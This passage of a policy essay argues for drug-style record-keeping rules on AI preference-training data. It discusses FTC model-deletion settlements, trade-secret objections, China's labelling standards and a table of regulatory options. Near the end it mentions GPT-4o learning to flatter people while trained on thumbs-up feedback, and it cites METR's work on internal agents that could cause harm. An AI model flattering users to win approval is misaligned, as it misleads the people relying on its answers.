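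A developer that saved the model before preference training can retrain it by removing the bad labels and repeating only the later stages. It would also have to check any models trained on the faulty model's output. Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls access to it. If the developer has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the model.

US regulators have made companies delete models over alleged misuse of personal data, but not over poor records. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its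 app Kurbo had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

Both companies settled, so neither case tested in court whether the FTC could force deletion on a developer that contested it. The cases were also based on deception or a lack of consent. A company that advertised labels from human experts while knowing that a chatbot had produced them might face a similar deception claim, but careless record-keeping would be harder to punish on these grounds.

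A deletion order is also hard to enforce without lineage records, because a company that does not know which models it trained on the data could say that none of them used it. Regulators would need to treat missing records as a reason for distrust. Otherwise, the companies with the worst records would be the least likely to be punished. Deletion would be excessive for a few hundred careless labels among a million. It makes more sense when data was deliberately fabricated or when the developer cannot show that a repair worked.

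### The case for binding rules, and the objections

Even without a law, developers have some reason to keep good records, because the records help them repair their own models. But developers do not bear all the harm that a faulty model causes, and good records could become evidence against them. Chalkidis found that their public documents have become less informative about human feedback since 2023. A law modeled on drug regulation would make developers responsible for their vendors' data as well as their own, giving them a strong reason to ask for the original records before paying.

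An inspector can check whether labels followed version 3 of the developer's instructions without deciding whether version 3 was wise. Record-keeping rules therefore do not require a regulator to decide what models should prefer. Giving a regulator that decision would be open to a serious objection, because nobody has agreed on a specification for good values comparable to a tablet's, such as 95 to 105 mg.

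China shows the danger of combining the two jobs. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of a 2024 draft of the labelling standard, notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The draft called for at least 30% of fine-tuning annotations to concern safety, while the final standard recommends at least 3% of all annotations. A government that can trace every label to a named person could find a rater who preferred an answer critical of the party. Coded identities reduce that risk only if the government cannot demand the key. Democracies should therefore limit inspectors to checking records and require them to show good reason before learning a rater's name.

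Developers may also object that their data is a trade secret. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's act partly on this ground, and argued that terms such as "high-level" and "datasets" were unconstitutionally vague. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a wiki article, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI thought the secrecy argument was weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply. Their compliance may only show that the act requires little. A full set of preference labels is far more valuable than a summary, because a competitor could train on it.

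Confidential inspection deals with most of this problem. FDA inspectors see how firms make drugs, and US law restricts what the agency can disclose about trade secrets. AI inspectors could work under similar limits and examine samples on the developer's premises. The public would have to rely on the inspectors' judgment, but it learns very little from the current summaries anyway.

Small developers have more reason to complain about cost, and the EU already makes some allowances for them. Orrick reports that the Omnibus extends simpler documentation and tailored penalty caps to companies with fewer than 750 staff and finances below a set ceiling. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and so becomes responsible for it under the Act, has to summarise only the data it added.

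Sampling also limits the cost of review. Under GB/T 45652, assessors check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training examples by hand for safety risks. At a minute each, that takes about 67 hours, however large the dataset is. Most companies that train models could afford to review a similar sample of preference records, but a vendor with five employees might struggle to. A law could put the duty on the developer and let it pay for the vendor's logging software.

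The hardest objection to answer is that developers would produce excellent paperwork and worse models. OpenAI's records of thumbs-up clicks could have passed an ALCOA audit while GPT-4o was learning to flatter people. Staff who spend their time satisfying auditors have less time to look for such problems. Ojewale and colleagues point out that documents such as model cards, which summarise a model for outsiders, are snapshots that staff often compile by hand around a release. Such documents are easy to embellish. This is harder to do with automatic logs, which inspectors can compare with payment records and repeated judgments, but even accurate logs do not show that the developer rewarded the right thing. AI developers would therefore need to test their models as well as keep records, as drug firms must do with their products.

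### Which rules to adopt

| Option | What developers would keep | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | ALCOA records for all training data and experiments | Nobody can hide a dataset by calling it experimental | Slows research and produces more records than inspectors can use |
| Release-critical data only | Full records for the data and tests behind models in real use | Concentrates effort on the models that affect people | Developers may dispute which data counts |
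| Voluntary standard | Whatever each developer accepts | Quick to introduce and easy to revise | Nobody has to comply or submit to inspection |

Drug rules do not treat an abandoned experiment like a drug on sale, but adopting them in full for AI training data would come close to doing so. A voluntary standard is useful for working out the details, but the developers most likely to ignore it are also those whose records most need checking.

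Binding rules for release-critical data seem the best choice, provided that "release" includes serious use inside the company. METR studied internal agents because they could cause harm before the public sees them. The rules should cover a model that writes training data for its successors or does much of a laboratory's research, even if the company never sells it. They should apply to every dataset in such a model's lineage and to every test the developer used to approve it. For other experiments, automatic logs would be enough.

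Regulators could base these rules on the logging and correction clauses of GB/T 45674. They could also require logs to include the order of responses and the version of the instructions, and leave out China's content rules and its duty to delete filtering data. The White House's standards for internal controls would be an early opportunity to try this in the United States. If those standards required companies to keep original records for release-critical data, the auditors in Illinois could have several months of records to examine when they start in 2028.
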